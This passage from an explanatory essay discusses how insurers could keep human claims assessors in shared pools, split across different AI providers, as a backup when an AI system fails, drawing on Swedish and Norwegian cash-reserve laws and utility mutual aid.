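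Insurers would probably behave much as the electricity companies did. If one insurer's AI started making strange decisions, the others would hold back their assessors until they knew their own AI was safe. Help could also be scarcer than after a storm, because a faulty model can affect its users everywhere at once, while a storm in New York leaves crews in Ohio free to help.

A pool of insurers should therefore include users of different AI systems. Suppose five insurers use provider A and five use provider B. Each needs 25 assessors to decide its urgent claims by hand, but only six while its AI works. They each employ 16 assessors instead of 25 and agree to share them. If A fails, each insurer that uses B lends ten to an insurer that uses A, which then has 26. Employing nine fewer assessors saves each insurer about £520,000 a year.

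The pool works only if visiting assessors are nearly as fast as the insurer's own staff. If visitors settled six claims a day instead of ten, each affected insurer could settle only 220 a day, too few to cover its urgent claims. If both providers failed together, all 160 assessors could settle at most 1,600 of the 2,500 urgent claims that arrive each day. The pool therefore saves money by giving up protection against a general failure and covering only a partial one.

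### Cash as a backup required by law

A government can also require organisations to maintain a reserve that protects everyone. Sweden and Norway, where people pay for almost everything electronically, do this with cash.

Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash at staffed tills, and banks have had to provide places to deposit it throughout the country, according to *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)* from the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament. The Riksdag also asked the government to consider extending the duty to some public services. The law, published in the official gazette Svensk författningssamling as *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026), covers only payments of up to roughly 5,900 kronor and 25 coins. It exempts shops that can't handle cash safely or that would have to close because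 of the cost.

Sweden's experience also shows how a firm can satisfy a rule while the reserve falls short. Problems with cash machines in 2025 made cash much harder to get for several months. Banks still met their legal target for access to places to withdraw cash, according to the *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank. The Riksbank now wants banks to count other companies' cash services towards the target only if they have a contract with them. A similar rule for insurers would stop them from counting temporary handlers whom nobody had promised to send. That rule alone would not be enough, because the agency could sign contracts with all ten insurers.

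Norway requires banks to prepare for a surge in demand for cash when electronic payments fail. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *New requirements on banks' contingency arrangements for cash* (2018) lets them hold less cash if they have good electronic backups. But using the electronic backup cuts off a large part of the cash backup, which weakens the case for this allowance. Many Norwegians withdraw cash at the tills of about 1,450 grocery shops, and Norges Bank points out that this service stops working when the shops' card terminals switch to their offline backup.

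Both countries also ask households to keep some cash at home. The Riksbank's *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* suggests 1,000 kronor per adult, enough for about a week of essential purchases. Cash at home is still available if a rush of withdrawals empties the cash machines. In a Norwegian survey, 42% of people said they had set aside cash for emergencies.

Even cash works as a fallback only when people know how to handle it, so Norges Bank advises shops to keep change ready and rehearse their plans regularly.

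### What a shared pool of people would need

The insurers could build a better pool than the agency's list. It would need a single register of named people, so that each person is counted only once. The register should record when each person last passed a test without AI. It should also record where they normally work, because a handler whose employer is also in trouble may not be able to leave. The pool's managers should be able to reach everyone without AI. If the agency matches people with jobs using the same model as its clients, it may fail along with them.

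Borrowed staff have to be useful soon after they arrive. ASAE Foundation's *Joining Forces for Disaster Recovery* describes how electricity companies give visiting crews any safety training they need and an overview of the local equipment. Borrowed claims handlers would need user accounts, authority to approve payments and a short guide to each insurer's policies. Insurers could save time by agreeing on one manual claims form and letting the handlers practise at several firms. Data protection rules might require agreements before outsiders could see customers' files.

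The pool needs a rule for sharing people out when there aren't enough. Suppose the agency serves its best customers first, and two insurers get 40 handlers each, a third gets 20 and the other seven get none. The first two can each settle 300 claims a day, including 50 routine ones, while the seven with no help can each settle only 60 of their 250 urgent claims. With an equal split, the ten insurers together could settle 100 more urgent claims a day. Sending handlers to the insurers with the largest backlogs of urgent claims would work even better when some had been hit harder than others.

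Somebody also has to pay for the pool in years when nobody needs it, and check that it still exists. The insurers could each pay a yearly fee. After a large storm, Pennsylvania's utility regulator reviewed how the affected companies had used their staff and mutual aid, and made ten recommendations (PA Environment Daily, 2026). An insurance regulator could do the same after an AI outage. For services that matter to the whole country, the state could conscript people. Sweden is expanding civil conscription, the civilian counterpart of military service, beyond areas such as municipal rescue services (The Local, 2026).

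Even a good pool would take time to send people, and in a common-mode failure it might not have enough. Each insurer should therefore keep some assessors of its own, much as Swedish households keep a week's cash at home. With 25 assessors, an insurer could decide its urgent claims on an ordinary day without help. It could then use the pool to handle storms, cover for sick colleagues and clear the growing queue of routine claims, where a lack of help would be less dangerous.
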